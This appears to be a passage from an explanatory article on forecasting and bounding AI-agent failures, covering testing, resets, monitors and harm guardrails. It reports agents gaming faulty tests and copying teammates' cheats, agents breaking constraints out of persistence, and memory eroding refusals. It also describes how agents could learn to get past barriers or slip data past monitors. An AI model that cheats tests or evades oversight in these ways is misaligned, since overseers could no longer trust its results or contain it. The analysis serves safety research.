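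A higher failure rate in longer tests does not by itself show a rising hazard. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests the same 180 scenarios against an adaptive attacker with limits of four and ten turns. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, so the short tests missed some failures. However, if the hazard per turn had been constant and every episode had used all its turns, the share would have risen to about 76%. Some episodes ended early, and some scenarios were probably much more dangerous than others, so these figures do not show whether the hazard rose within any one scenario.

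### When failure is certain in the long run

Shen and colleagues also prove a condition under which an agent that keeps running must eventually fail. They number the moments at which the agent could break a rule k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that at moment k, after every possible safe history, the hazard is at least εₖ. The chance of surviving the first n moments is then at most

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ e^(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ))

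If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the agent eventually fails with probability 1.

An agent can have a positive hazard at every moment and still never fail. If the hazard is 1/2 at the first moment, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, the hazards add up to 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of never failing. Erasing the context or repeating the rules can also keep the sum of the hazards finite.

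Even when failure is certain eventually, it may take a long time. If the hazard is 1% at the first moment, 0.5% at the second, 0.33% at the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain, but the chance of a failure in the first million moments is only about 13%. A developer would need a minimum for the hazard to use the theorem as a forecast, and a test record without failures can provide only a maximum for the tested steps.

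### Failed attempts and saved memories

An agent may learn from blocked attempts what to try next, even though those attempts can look like evidence of safety. Suppose an agent's first attempt to get past a barrier has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. Testers who reset the agent before each attempt will measure a 0.1% success rate and forecast a 9.5% chance of success within 100 attempts. If the agent remembers its failures, its chance of success within 100 attempts is more than 99%.

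Developers train agents to keep trying because persistence helps with long tasks. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented constraint. With greater persistence, the violation rate rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. It fell back to roughly the lower rate only when the user questioned the basis of each action before allowing the next. Tests with an attentive supervisor may therefore understate the violation rate of agents that customers leave unsupervised.

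Some agents also save what they learn for later runs. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent built on a large Qwen3 model that distilled strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights did not change. In a separate test of whether accumulated memory leads to undesirable behaviour, none of the models behaved unsafely without memory.

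The increase can be sudden. According to the same work, a specific incident in the agent's experience can trigger it. A developer who tested the agent after 10 runs and again after 20 might see no trend, even if the memory saved in run 21 made every later run more dangerous.

### Agents that copy each other

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents influence each other in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

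In most of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked any program that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

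Seeing honest agents fail also made cheating more common. No agent in a team of seven cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Neighbours worked on the same problem, which could explain part of that gap. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

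The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The exact zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3.5% on its cheating rate in this situation. The agents in the networks used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

If agents share files or messages, boundary crossings could spread among them in the same way as cheating on a test. Suppose each failure leads to R further ones on average. When R is below 1, each spontaneous failure results in an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total. With R = 0.9, an agent that fails spontaneously once in a million runs would produce about ten failures in a million deployed runs. When R is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until few unaffected agents are left. Tests of isolated agents measure only the spontaneous rate, so developers have to test groups of agents to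 estimate R.

### Longer tests and complete resets

Testing at full length solves the problem in the running example. With a failure probability of 4.9%, 60 runs of 2,000 steps have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. They take 120,000 steps, less than a tenth of what the developer used on 500-step runs that could not reveal the failure. The result is a forecast before deployment, assuming that no deployed run lasts longer than the tests and that the agent is the same in both.

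The developer can instead limit how long each agent runs. If the software erases everything after 500 steps and starts a fresh agent, no agent in the example reaches step 1,501. The failure-free record then applies to each 500-step segment, and the developer can forecast the failure rate over four consecutive segments.

Some evidence suggests that resets work. Within one conversation, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in agents' memories, also reports that attacks succeeded much less often after the researchers removed the memory.

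But an agent usually needs to carry some information over during a task of 2,000 steps, and a partial reset may make things worse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents with full, compressed and padded contexts on decision tasks of up to 32 steps. Success fell fastest with the compressed context. This comparison measures task success, but compression can also affect safety rules. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, one summary-based method raised a small Qwen model's rate of unsafe completions from 31.1% to 35.3%.

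A reset also has to cover the environment, because erasing an agent's memory does not remove a credential it saved in a file.

### Retesting after every update

A weight update produces a new model, and the old model's record applies to it only if the developer can show that the new model is no worse. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital that retrains its clinical assistant every week. They point out that each update changes both the model's confidence scores and the chance that an answer with a given score is wrong. A threshold that was safe in earlier tests is therefore not guaranteed to be safe after the update.

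The straightforward remedy is to test every version. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all 52 bounds from a year of weekly updates has to divide the 5% error allowance among them. After n clean runs, each bound is then about 7/n instead of 3/n, so keeping each bound at 0.001 would take about 7,000 clean runs a week. These tests give a forecast for each version, assuming the model stays fixed until the next test.

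Li and colleagues help developers decide when to stop testing by putting an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen in tests. The bound is *anytime-valid*, meaning that its confidence level holds no matter how often developers check it or when they stop. In simulated testing based on 4,961 real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the bound fell below 10% after about 3,000 sessions on average.

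This is also a forecast before release, though 10% is far above the rates that matter for containment. The proof assumes that the chance of an unseen kind of failure never rises, which is true as long as the agent and its tasks stay the same. An agent that learns a new way to fail would break this assumption. If the mix of tasks changes, the method can correct for it, provided the developer knows how much more or less common each task will be in deployment.

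### A cap that holds after every history

The developer doesn't need to predict how the agent will change if something outside the agent caps the per-step hazard whatever the agent has learned. Keeping the failure probability of a 2,000-step run below one in a million requires a cap of 5 in 10 billion per step. That cap has to come from the design of the barrier, as it does for a machine with no network connection.

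Shen and colleagues built a more flexible barrier. A language model stores each safety rule when the user states it, and repeats the rule when a related task begins. An ordinary program checks every action the agent proposes against the active rules, and blocks or repairs any action that breaks one. With this system, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 long-history runs in which the user did not repeat the rule, and it safely completed 94.0% of the tasks, compared with 76.3% without the system.

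The 515 runs cover 103 tasks, so if the task alone determined the outcome, the 95% bound would be 2.9%. Other models still broke rules despite the barrier, at rates up to 7.2%. The checking program is deterministic, but it can enforce only the rules that the language model has recognised, stored and activated correctly. The barrier therefore caps the hazard only if the model completes those steps correctly after every possible history. A developer who can establish this can use the cap as a forecast before deployment. Otherwise, the barrier is still a useful safeguard, but its failure rate is unknown.

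### Monitoring after release

Developers can also use anytime-valid methods to monitor a deployed agent. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀ and a higher, worrying rate r, and starts with an evidence score of 1. Each failed run multiplies the score by r/p₀, and each clean run multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p₀). If each run's chance of failure is at most p₀, whatever happened in earlier runs, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can stop the deployment if it does.

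In the running example, p₀ is the constant-hazard ceiling of 0.4% and r is 4.9%. Each failure multiplies the score by about 12, and each clean run reduces it by about 4.5%. At the true rate of 4.9%, the alarm would typically come with the second or third failure, after roughly 50 runs. That is far fewer than 49,000 failures, but the alarm still comes only after failures have occurred. If the developer started 10,000 runs at once and learned of failures only when the runs ended, about 490 would already have failed.

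Choosing a single r leaves a gap. At a steady failure rate of 1%, this monitor would probably never raise an alarm, because the score shrinks on average, and a million runs would produce about 10,000 failures. Singh averages the scores for many values of r and proves that, even against an attacker who watches the monitor, the number of failures above p₀ × (number of runs) cannot exceed

√(½H × [ln(H/0.05) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1

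where H is the planned number of runs. With a million runs and p₀ = 0.4%, this allows about 6,300 extra failures. With p₀ at one in a million, it allows about 350,000, so the guarantee says almost nothing about the rarest failures. The monitor itself may still raise an early alarm at that setting, since even one failure would be strong evidence against such a low rate.

Khosravi and Huo's method for continually updated models has a similar limit. It releases an answer only if the answer's confidence score meets a threshold that the accumulated evidence supports. This keeps the share of bad answers among those released below a chosen level, such as 5%, plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N released answers. After a million released answers, 1/√N is still one in 1,000. The method also needs an automatic check that recognises bad answers, and its guarantee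 covers only what that check can detect.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor may have little or no power to detect a change if the developer chose a measure that does not respond to it. For example, a count of blocked network requests would miss an agent that has learned to pass data out through an approved service.

Some monitors try to predict failures during a run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models a run as a series of moves between safety states and uses past runs to estimate how likely each state is to lead to a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. Its false-positive rate was 11.8%, which would mean 118,000 false alarms in a million safe runs if the rate applied to each run. Its predictions assume that the agent moves between states as it did in past runs, so the monitor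 may give less warning if the agent has learned to reach a violation in fewer steps.

Developers could also update the estimate as evidence comes in. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a model that continually infers how much risk comes from a system's data, hardware and algorithms, and adjusts their use to keep the total risk within a budget. They assume each of these risks changes slowly. This again assumes a limit on how fast the hazard can change, which a sudden jump would violate.

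### Bounding the harm of each action

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes safety tests as spot checks, which use special cases to estimate an AI's general risk. The alternative is to estimate an upper bound on the chance that each action will cause harm in context, just before the agent takes it, and to block the action if the bound is too high.

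*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the chance that a proposed action causes harm. The method starts with a list of theories about how the world behaves, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities with each observation. Each theory also gives a chance that the action causes harm. The average of these chances could be too low if the correct theory has a low posterior probability, so the method uses only the most probable theories and takes the worst case among them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm given by any theory it keeps.

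| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 1% | 20% |

With a = 0.05, the method keeps A and B, and the bound is 1 in 10,000. With a = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the bound is 20%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if a is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the method keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it keeps the true theory, the bound is not too low. The proof doesn't require observations to be independent or come from a fixed distribution, because a theory can describe how the agent and its environment change.

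In the rising-hazard case, suppose theory A is that the hazard is always zero, and theory B is that it jumps to 1 in 10,000 after step 1,500. Under both theories, 500-step tests are certain to find no failures, so the results don't change the theories' relative probabilities. If B began with enough weight, the method keeps it and treats step 1,501 as dangerous. But clean tests can't add B if it was not on the list to begin with.

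*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the proof, mainly criticizes the guarantee for requiring the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior. There is no weaker guarantee for a list that contains only a good approximation of the true theory. Checking that the list is adequate for an agent in open-ended use is close to the original safety problem.

Making the method more cautious also makes it reject more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a game in which an agent chose among ten options at each of up to 25 steps, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires a to be below 0.00005. When a was close to zero, the method prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. When a was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

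The game was small enough for Bengio and colleagues to calculate every probability exactly. For a real agent, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and they leave open how to correct for the network's errors or stop the agent from finding actions whose danger the network underestimates. Until someone solves these problems, the method cannot give a developer a failure rate before release. Even with exact probabilities, the developer would not know in advance how many useful actions the guardrail would block.
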